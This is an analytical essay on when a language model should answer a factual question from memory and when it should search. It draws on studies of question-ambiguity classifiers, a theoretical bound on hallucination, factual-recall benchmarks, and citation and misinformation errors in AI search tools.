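The question about the capital of Georgia shows why the grid helps. Each of the five Atlanta answers contradicts each of the five Tbilisi answers, in both directions, so 50 of the 90 pairs are contradictions. The Colosseum grid has entailments (Rome to Italy) and neutral pairs (Italy to Rome) but no real conflict, and the desk grid is almost entirely neutral. If the model invents one false answer and the other nine agree, there are at most 18 contradictions, all in the false answer's row and column. Lee and colleagues planted false answers of this kind during training and penalised the network when its output changed.

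They collected 4,703 queries from four sources, trained the system on 3,762 of them and tested it on 471. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of a class's members the system finds with how often that label is correct when assigned (100 is perfect). Both columns use Qwen2.5-14B. In the second, the model chooses a label by reasoning from only a description of the four classes.

| Class | ARCHIVE | Prompted model |
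|---|---|---|
| Broken or unfinished | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Ambiguous but well formed | 65.9 | 59.3 |
| Closed | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| Open-ended | 94.8 | 77.8 |

ARCHIVE was also about 16 times faster than the prompted model, taking 0.13 seconds per query against 2.13. Its average F1 across the four classes was 85.6, and 80.7 when it used only the wording, without the grid. This appears to support the premise, since most of what the system needs is in the question itself.

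There are two reasons for caution. First, Lee and colleagues gave the model a relevant Wikipedia passage wherever they had one, and a router that hasn't yet decided whether to search won't have that. On factual queries, the F1 for spotting ambiguous ones was 76.8 with the passage and 61.3 without. Passages from an ordinary retriever brought the score back to 76.8, but they lowered ARCHIVE's F1 for recognising unambiguous queries from 85.7 to 80.5. A router may therefore need to search for Georgia to find out that there are two, before it can decide whether to search.

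The other reason is that the classes largely follow the sources. Of the 996 open-ended queries, 948 came from Dolly-15K, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training chatbots, and only 65 of the queries from Dolly-15K belonged to any other class. Suppose a rule ignored the question's meaning and called every Dolly query open-ended. Over the whole collection, its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 948}{1{,}013 + 996} \approx 94.4\%$$

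ARCHIVE scored 94.8 on the test queries, but the test can't rule out that it may have relied on the style of the source. The scores for ambiguous and closed queries are more informative, because most queries in both classes came from AmbigNQ, so their style reveals less about which class they belong to. ARCHIVE did worst on these two classes.

### An easy test and a hard one

A recent model may need no such machinery for clear cases. Hu, Tandon and Arora (2026), in *DIVERGE*, describe a system that searches the web repeatedly for different viewpoints on an open-ended question. On a question with one answer the repetition is wasted, so they added a single line to the prompt, telling the model to identify closed-ended queries and stop early. On a mix of SimpleQA and open-ended questions, it did so with 99% accuracy. (The system still searches once for closed-ended questions, so here the label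 decides how long to search, not whether to.)

That is much better than any of ARCHIVE's results on closed queries, but the mix of questions is also much easier. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA's questions to have short, indisputable answers, typically a name or a date. The open-ended questions in the rest of the paper are requests such as "What are some of the cheapest mountains to climb in the world?" A test that joins two collections like these leaves out the borderline cases, because the makers of each collection selected clear examples of their own kind. The two sets of questions also differ in length and style, so a classifier can use those differences to separate them without detecting how many answers a question has.

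Real users don't screen their questions for ambiguity. AmbigQA classes more than half of the Google queries it examined as ambiguous. Under a stricter definition, Lee and colleagues still count 414 of the 1,679 queries they kept, or about a quarter, as ambiguous. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, about 16% of TriviaQA questions are ambiguous, even though trivia enthusiasts wrote them with single answers in mind. And when Ceron and colleagues asked trained annotators to sort real queries into factoid and analytical, the annotators often disagreed. If a quarter of real traffic is borderline and a classifier can only guess on that part, its overall accuracy would be about 87% even with 99% accuracy on the rest (0.75 × 99 + 0.25 × 50). A better classifier wouldn't fix this, because the borderline questions have no agreed label to predict.

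A harder case is a question whose wording is clear but doesn't contain the information a router needs. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) collects 12,553 unsolved research questions in biomedicine, such as whether treatments that improve the brain's waste clearance could slow Alzheimer's disease. "Open" here means unsolved, not open-ended, and many of the questions would have a single answer if anyone knew it. At first, a language model judged whether each question was still open by how its source had framed it, and it labelled none of them as answered or unknown.

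Jeong then had a program gather later evidence, such as papers that cited the source and the current status of clinical trials, and had a model judge the questions again from that evidence alone. In a random sample of 200 questions, the status label changed for 56.5%, and 14% became "unknown". The exact figure is uncertain because a changed label doesn't necessarily mean that someone had found the answer, and the second judge was also a language model. But these caveats don't easily explain why the first model never labelled a question "answered" or "unknown".

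This result can't be fairly compared with the 99%, because the two studies test different properties. Hu and colleagues tested whether a question asks for one thing, which its form usually reveals. Jeong tested whether anyone has found the answer yet, which depends on facts outside the question. The question about Alzheimer's disease would be worded the same after a successful trial. The premise therefore holds fairly well for the form of a question but fails for the existence of an answer, and the rule needs both. The question about the harbour official's birthday has the right form for lookup, but there may be no record of the date.

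### Questions of both kinds

Many questions are partly factual and partly open-ended. One of the real prompts that Hu and colleagues used as open-ended is a request for a Taco Bell meal with good macros (the balance of protein, fat and carbohydrate) and no beans. Whether a dish contains beans and how much protein it has are facts, but what counts as "good" depends on the person, and several meals might do. Another user asked which websites in the UK sell alternative clothes to suit a 32-year-old man who wants to dress more adventurously. The advice is a matter of taste, but whether a shop exists and sells in the UK is a fact. A router with only two labels will probably classify both requests as open-ended and skip the lookup, as it would with the dispute over the hedge.

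One solution is to split the request and route each part, so that the menu comes from a search and the choice of meal from the model. Another is to split the answer into separate claims, which a system could look up before replying. Hu and colleagues had a model split their answers into claims to measure how varied the answers were. Two people checked more than 50 examples and judged 92% of the claims to be properly separate. The answer about cheap mountains became five claims, the first being that Mount Fuji is one of the cheapest mountains in the world to climb.

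Yet the claim about Mount Fuji is also mixed. The entry fee is a fact, but whether the climb is cheap depends on which costs are included. This answer covered mainly equipment, for a climber who was assumed to own boots and warm clothes already, and it would be wrong for someone who has to fly to Japan. Splitting makes the pieces smaller, but a piece can still be a mix of both kinds.

A router may not need to determine whether a question has one answer, because an unnecessary search and a missed one differ in cost. At Anthropic's prices, looking up a single fact usually costs no more than 3 cents in search fees. Suppose that a wrong fact would cost the user a dollar and that a search would correct it half the time. Searching then pays for itself whenever the chance of such an error is above 6% (0.03 ÷ 0.5). This calculation leaves out the cost of processing the pages and the harm a misleading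 page can do, so the true threshold is higher. On this approach, the router has to estimate the chance that the model's answer will contain a wrong fact, rather than the number of answers the question has.

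## When a model can answer a determinate question without looking it up

How often a model gets a determinate question wrong depends on the kind of fact involved. The harbour official's birthday is arbitrary, since nothing else about the official implies it, and few texts, if any, contain it. The capital of France is just as arbitrary, but a vast number of texts contain it. A model can work out the number of divisors of 196 without ever having read it. The rule's second premise, that lookup is more reliable than the model alone, does not distinguish between these cases.

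### Why models invent birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors like this even if every sentence in the training data is true. They published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

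The argument starts with an easier task than writing, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones, in the proportions in which they occur in the training data, and the other half are errors chosen at random. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives the statement a probability above $1/|E|$. Kalai and colleagues prove that

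$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of test statements that it misjudges, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training data that consist of statements above the threshold. When $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$ are small, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging.

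The factor of two arises differently for the two kinds of misjudgement. If the model judges a false statement valid, it assigns that statement a probability above $1/|E|$. The test includes the statement with probability only $1/(2|E|)$, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the output error rate as to the test error rate.

Suppose the model classifies some true statements as invalid, and these make up 30% of the training data and therefore 15% of the test. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold also make up 30% of its output. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output. Almost all of that 30% must therefore be false.

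Take someone whose birthday is missing from the training data. The model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the model judges every date invalid. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0, and the bound comes to

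$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 0.9973$$

A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

How often a model faces such a question depends on how many birthdays its training data lacks. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method Alan Turing devised for judging what a sample has missed. Suppose the training data gives Einstein's birthday in four sentences, Marie Curie's in three, and those of three minor officials in one each. Three of the ten sentences are about someone who appears only once, so the estimate is that about 30% of further birthday sentences would be about people who aren't in the data, though a sample of ten makes this very rough. The model could memorise the three officials' birthdays perfectly. Its errors come from the people it has never encountered, and the number of officials is used only to estimate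 how many of those people there are.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues conclude, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With $N$ training examples, of which a share $sr$ are facts that appear once, the error rate is at least

$$sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

with a probability of 99% or more. For $sr$ = 0.2 and a perfectly calibrated model, this is 18% with 100 million examples but only 8% with one million. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20% in the larger case, so the bound is close to the best that such a model can do.

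### What the bound assumes and leaves out

The theorem applies to facts with one correct answer that is random, independent of every other fact, and written in only one way. Birthdays fit this well, but birthplaces fit less well because a surname often suggests a country, which lets a model guess better than chance.

The theorem also assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training data mentions it. Kalai and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the assumption fails, but there could be fewer. If the training data includes many obituaries while users mostly ask about celebrities, the share of facts that appear only once would overstate how often users get a wrong date.

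It is reasonable to assume that a model fresh from pretraining is calibrated. If $\delta$ were not zero, rescaling the model's probabilities would make it better at predicting the training text, so training tends to push $\delta$ towards zero. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, which can make it less calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after this further training.

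A system can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one that consists of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and that outputs "I don't know" to anything else. This system makes no errors, and it avoids the bound because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the training text does, which makes $\delta$ large. Lookup alone would not be enough, since they write that their analysis also covers models that search. A language model with no database could avoid the bound in the same way, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain.

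Even after the later training, chatbots often guess. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but they got three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". They put much of the blame on tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. A model that abstained would make fewer errors, but someone who wanted the harbour official's birthday would still need to look it up.

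The bound gives only a minimum error rate, and a model's actual rate can be well above it. Repetition in the training data lowers the minimum, and few published works should appear there only once, because authors list them on websites and CVs and other authors cite them. Yet invented references are among the best-known errors that language models make. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

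### Facts that many texts repeat

For capital cities, the share of one-off facts is about zero, so the bound sets no minimum error rate, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023) measured how accuracy varies with a subject's popularity, using about 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and Wikipedia page views as the measure of popularity. The models of the time did much better on popular subjects than on obscure ones, and larger models improved mainly on the popular ones. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while models without it remained competitive on the most popular ones.

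Page views are only a proxy for repetition in the training text, because they count today's readers. Repetition also helps only when the repeated claim is true. Kalai and colleagues point out that models can learn common misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their training data, although later training removes some of them.

Since 2023, models have become much better at obscure facts. Google made SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, from OpenAI's SimpleQA by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answers. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on these questions rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, reports on its page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that this model scored 74%, an Anthropic model released two weeks earlier scored 47%, and the best score of any model is 94%.

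These questions are harder than most. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the original writers chose questions that GPT-4 found difficult, and a later round of filtering used three newer models. In the earlier example, a three-cent search was worthwhile when the chance of a wrong fact was above 6%. A model that scores 94% has a 6% error rate on these questions, so its error rate on ordinary ones would probably be well below that threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 26% wrong, so searching is still worthwhile for it on questions this hard.

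The 94% score is limited evidence of how well models recall rare facts. The questions are public, and each copy online makes the facts in them slightly less rare. Epoch AI suspects that one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, was trained on the test material. The test also covers only facts that people could find and check, because someone had to know each answer to mark it, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can recall facts as poorly recorded as the harbour official's birthday.

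Epoch AI also tells the models to guess, to measure what they know. When it asked the questions without that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 64% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. A model that gets 47% right when told to guess won't necessarily give wrong answers to the other 53% in ordinary use, because it may decline to answer some of them.

Knowing more facts doesn't guarantee fewer wrong answers. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on AA-Omniscience, its test that weighs the facts a model recalls against the ones it invents. The model scored 40, seven points ahead of the previous leader, but *Behold Mythos!* reports that it ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. Anthropic similarly found that its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book factual questions, and gave more correct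 answers but also more incorrect ones.

Artificial Analysis also found that, among models whose parameters are public, larger ones generally recall more facts. This is consistent with the limit on how many facts each parameter can store. It also suggests that a router should not use the same list of facts to look up for every model, since a small model would need to look up many facts that a large one can recall.

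### Stored facts that the wording hides

Whether a model recalls a stored fact can depend on how someone asks for it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, demonstrated this with Pythia-410M, a small language model. They invented countries and capitals that it could not have seen before, and trained two copies of the model in two stages.

In the first stage, one copy was trained on facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and a command. In the second stage, both copies were trained identically on new facts, all written as statements. Jang and colleagues then asked for the new capitals in several ways, two of which had not appeared in either copy's training. The table gives the share of capitals each copy produced correctly in a run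 that also included currencies, populations, founders and birth years.

| Request | Copy trained on statements only | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 0.983 | 0.999 |
| "The capital of X:" | 0.200 | 0.996 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.002 | 0.970 |

Both copies had learned the capitals, but the copy trained only on statements almost never gave one when the request looked like an item in a list. Ending that request with "is" instead of a colon raised its accuracy from 0.002 to 0.814. In a separate run with capitals only, four times as much training on the new facts left its accuracy on the list request at zero. Earlier practice with forms other than statements did help, even when it used the wrong capitals.

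Jang and colleagues also kept the list request as it was but replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with the state that the ordinary statement produces. Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963, so the model must already have contained the capitals.

This is an extreme case. Current chatbots are trained on a huge variety of questions, and even Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, got 60% of the capitals right on the list request without such help. Wording may still explain some of the recall failures that *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found in leading models, though the two studies tested very different models.

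A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the model lacked the fact. Rephrasing the question or letting the model reason might have produced the right answer, and either could use fewer resources than a search. But it is hard to tell which wording will work, or whether the model has the fact at all.

### Retrieval for facts and for sums

Retrieving a passage can help a model use something it has already learned. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters and gave them five retrieved passages with each question. Some passages came from the model's training data and others from held-out text. For models of 728 million parameters or more, passages from the training data gave 72 to 92% of the improvement that held-out passages gave, so most of the benefit did not require new material.

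The benefit of retrieval varied with the kind of question. Singh and colleagues read the retrieved passages and found that they sometimes supplied the one number or date the model needed. Asked when anyone was last on the moon, a model answered "200 years ago" without retrieval and 1972 with passages about the Apollo missions. For the year the first Australian prime minister was elected, the answer changed from 1977 to 1901. These questions came from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. Retrieval also helped on SimpleQA.

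Retrieval made little difference on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The retrieved passages were mostly worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Occasionally one contained something useful, such as the number of pints in a gallon, but the problems usually include all the information needed to solve them.

The contrast is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it. On the factual questions, retrieval mainly raised the probability that the models assigned to the correct answer, and the share of exactly correct answers on SimpleQA and Natural Questions hardly changed. Even when Singh and colleagues put the correct answer into the search query, SimpleQA results improved only modestly. Models this small probably can't solve many GSM8K problems with or without help, which would also make retrieval look useless there.

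These results are also hard to extrapolate to larger models. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in the smallest models, but it raised multiple-choice accuracy most in the largest ones, perhaps because they were better at using what they read. The study gives no simple reason to expect retrieval to stop mattering as models grow.

Counting letters is a clearer example of a determinate question that doesn't call for lookup. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so there was no missing fact to look up. But language models read text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

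The bound on one-off facts doesn't apply to questions like this, because the answers follow a pattern that a model can learn. A model that has never seen "DEEPSEEK" can still count its letters, but reading a million other birthdays won't help it work out the harbour official's. Reasoning also has limits. An encrypted message has one correct decryption, which a computer could in principle find by trying every key. With good encryption that would take far too long, so the right response for a model without the key is "I don't know".

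### A proof that no source contained

Until November 2026, nobody knew whether the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was true. Roughly, it says that no quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random data, for most inputs, after reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer must. "Is the conjecture true?" was a determinate question, but a search could only have shown that it was open.

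A startup called Physical Superintelligence then set a research system to work on it, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the system found a proof on the third day. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also read and understood it. The system may have consulted sources while working, but none could have given it the proof.

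A checker makes it possible to use a generator that is usually wrong. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. Without a checker, someone would have to find the few good proofs among nearly 500 bad ones. With one, the system can discard the failures automatically. (Attempts at a hard problem are not really independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same places, so the true odds would be lower.)

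The same method fails for the harbour official's birthday. A model could list all 365 dates, and one would be right, but no calculation could show which. The only check is a record of the birth, and finding that record is a lookup. So whether generation can replace lookup on a determinate question depends partly on whether something other than a source can verify the answer. A proof checker can verify answers in mathematics, and running a program can verify answers to some questions about code.

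Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but people still have to check that the statement means the same as the original conjecture. A mistake in translating the conjecture could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem, which is one reason for experts to read the result. Now that the proof is public, a search can answer the question in seconds, so the rule would correctly send it to lookup.

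## Where search and databases get determinate questions wrong

Sending a determinate question to lookup helps only if the right answer comes back. A search for the harbour official's birthday can fail at four points:

1. **Source:** no page gives the date, or the page that does is wrong.
2. **Search:** a correct page exists, but the search misses it.
3. **Reading:** the search finds the page, but the model takes the date of the official's appointment for the date of birth.
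4. **Citation:** the model gives the right date but links to a page that doesn't contain it.

If each of the four steps works 95% of the time, all four work only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). However, even when a step fails, the model may still answer correctly from its training data, so a high share of correct answers doesn't prove that the lookup worked.

### Correct answers with links that don't support them

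Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, written from web pages by a version of its Gemini model. At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tested them on OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives the main figures from 4,326 searches. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

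Oumi's software ran each search, took a screenshot of the Overview and copied the passages it cited. GPT-5 then compared the answer with the reference, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked every claim in the Overview against the passages. An Overview that gives the right date but makes one unsupported claim about the person's career therefore counts as not fully supported. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims.

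A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own corrected subset. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on the two sets. That difference is still large compared with the 9% of answers that GPT-5 marked wrong. Google's point about typical searches is also fair, since SimpleQA is unusually hard and the Overviews are probably more accurate on everyday questions. But harder questions don't clearly excuse poor links, since a system that finds the answer to an obscure question can still cite the page it came from.

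A more serious problem with the figures on support is that Oumi checked only the passages that the Overviews cited, not the rest of each page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used the full text of the pages. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, collected 7,583 Overviews and had a language model split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims:

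- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. One Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The 11% unsupported rate is much lower than Oumi's 33%. Part of the gap probably comes from reading whole pages, and part from the searches, since over half of the trending ones were about sports. The two teams also used different models to check the claims. Even at 11%, the average Overview, with about 13 claims, had more than one that its sources did not support.

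AI search tools used to give worse links. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a February 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight of these tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Grok 3 and Gemini cited invented or broken addresses. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and never declined to answer.

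Tracing an excerpt is an unusual request, and some of the publishers had blocked the tools, so 60% is not an error rate for ordinary questions. The tools are also long out of date. When Xu and colleagues downloaded the pages that AI Overviews cited in 2026, they got text from more than 99% of those they tried, which suggests that invented web addresses have become rare there. The remaining problem is that some of the real pages it cites don't contain the claim.

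The evidence that lookup is more accurate is mixed. The Overviews' 91% is well above the 72.1% that Gemini 3 Pro scored without search on SimpleQA Verified, and according to The Decoder, the Overviews were probably running on a smaller version of Gemini 3. So search seems to help Google's own models a lot. But the best model on SimpleQA Verified scored 94% without search. The question sets differ slightly and the 94% may be inflated, so these scores don't prove that the best model beats search, but they make it hard to assume that looking up a short fact is always more reliable.

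### The right document and the wrong passage

Some of the Overviews' errors were plain misreadings. For a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the right website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the Overview said there was no record of his induction. For a question about the river to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism page, but the Overview named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

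Misreadings like these seem to be much less common than failed searches. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, from services in six regions. Of 12,600 responses, 1,497 were wrong, or about 12%. Three language models sorted the errors by cause:

- In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found anything relevant enough.
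- In 32.7%, it had found a page on a related subject and answered from that.
- Six other causes accounted for the rest.

When a chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it.

Accuracy was 79.3% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five services. The chatbots read Hindi well, but their searches often returned English pages. One question was about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English industry site that gave 10 to 12%, and answered 10%.

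The test marked that answer wrong because it differed from the article. But the industry site may not have been wrong, since it and the article may have counted sailors differently. Some of the errors in the "related page" group may be disagreements between sources. The BBC also blocks many AI companies from copying its pages, so a chatbot that respects the block can miss an article that a person would find easily.

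A wrong detail in the question can also mislead a chatbot. When the researchers changed one fact in each question, such as who had made a statement, accuracy for four leading models fell from 88–96% to between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time.

Even a search limited to reliable documents can return the wrong passage. *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, Alaba and colleagues, 2026) draws 4,138 questions from 204 World Bank reports on African economies. These reports repeat the same statistics for different years, countries and forecasts. For each question, the paper's search system returned five chunks of 1,000 characters. On the 826 test questions, at least one chunk came from the right report 96% of the time, but at least one supported the answer only 50% of the time.

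For the question "What is the inflation rate of Somalia in 2024?", the reference answer was 5.6%, the figure for December. The search returned a nearby paragraph with the year's average, and the model answered 5.5%. In another case, a model gave Ghana's projected poverty rate for 2025 as 53.8% instead of 53.3%, because it used a planning target from the same report. A reader with only a rough idea of the figures would not notice either error.

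The Somalia question is also less determinate than it looks. It could refer to the December rate or the annual average, so both answers are defensible. A better search could have returned both figures, but the system would still have had to state which was which.

### Single facts and lists

Ajayi and colleagues tested each model with no documents, with the passage that contains the answer, and with the five retrieved chunks. The table gives the results for Qwen 3.6 35B, a mid-sized model, and the retrieval scores for GPT-5.5, a much stronger one. The scores run from 0 to 1 and mostly measure how much a model's words overlap with the reference answer, but for multiple choice they depend on the letter the model picks.

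| Question type | Qwen, no documents | Qwen, given the passage | Qwen, with retrieval | GPT-5.5, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 0.030 | 0.572 | 0.689 | 0.761 |
| List | 0.008 | 0.187 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Multiple choice | 0.704 | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.866 |
| Comparison | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.477 | 0.533 |
| Explanation from several claims | 0.272 | 0.313 | 0.415 | 0.399 |

The rise from 0.030 to 0.689 on single facts strongly supports lookup. Few people would expect a model to remember a country's forecast from a recent report. However, the score measures word overlap with the reference answer, not the share of correct answers. If the reference is "5.6 percent", the bare answer "5.5 percent" gets 0.5 for the matching word, while a correct answer in a full sentence loses points for its extra words.

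List questions are determinate too. "What are the components of the Guinea-Bissau Human Capital Project?" has a fixed set of five answers, yet Qwen scored only 0.084 on such questions with retrieval. One reason is that a list can need several passages, while a single fact needs one. If each of five items is in a different chunk and the search finds each chunk half the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding all five is about 3% (0.5⁵).

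Qwen scored only 0.187 even when given the right passage, so scattered evidence can't be the whole explanation. Ajayi and colleagues found that models often stop early. Given the passage about the Guinea-Bissau project, one model listed three of the five components and then summarised the rest. With retrieval, it listed two.

Stopping early can't account for such low scores either. For lists, the score combines precision $P$, the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the correct items that it names. A model that names two of the five components in the expected words gets

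$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.4}{1 + 0.4} \approx 0.57$$

An average of 0.084 means that most of Qwen's items did not match the reference. Some were probably correct but worded differently. Models tended to replace official titles with general descriptions, such as "welfare initiatives" for the National Social Protection Commission, which lowers the score heavily. Other items were missing because models had instructions to output "Information not provided" when the documents did not contain enough information, and they did this even when they could have given part of the list.

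So part of the gap between single facts and lists comes from the marking. But GPT-5.5 also did far worse on lists than on single facts, and a person who asks for all five components and gets two has a real problem. The routing rule treats both kinds of question alike because both have a bounded answer. When a search returns five chunks, the number of passages an answer depends on matters at least as much as whether the answer is bounded.

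### False and outdated sources

A model can find a relevant page and read it correctly but still give a wrong answer because the page itself is wrong. Chatbots became more exposed to this problem once they could search the web. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots with false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

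NewsGuard says web search led chatbots to answer from unreliable pages instead of declining. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reports that some chatbots confused established newspapers with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them. NewsGuard's audit alone can't show that search was the cause, because both the models and the false claims changed during the year. But controlled experiments have also found that search can make models less likely to abstain.

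The share of responses that neither repeated the false claim nor declined to answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the prompts the chatbots answered, the share with a false claim rose from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, much less than a doubling. Whether the change was for the worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

The audit also lacked a comparison with ordinary search, which NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) provides. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. They asked six chatbots with web access and four search engines all 30 questions, and also examined the AI summaries from three of the search engines.

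The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR compared them with search results and AI summaries by counting how often each failed to challenge a false story at all. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically, so a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass. Even by this generous standard, the search results failed more often than the chatbots, and the AI summaries failed more often than either. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

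The test had only 30 questions, so small differences between products mean little. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context. Still, the results suggest that a model can improve on a list of links by weighing the sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included the caveat that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data.

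Other responses relied on a false source despite this weighing. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

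Chatbots did better here than in the Stanford test, where one altered detail ruined their accuracy. All six, for instance, corrected the question "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which Russia had in fact shelled. A likely reason is that journalists and fact-checkers had already written about the monastery, whereas nobody publishes a correction to a detail that a researcher has just invented. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that he had seen a similar pattern in his own work, with AI tools wrong more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. If a genealogy site had the harbour official's birthday wrong, probably no other page would contradict it.

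A published correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after the charity published its corrections.

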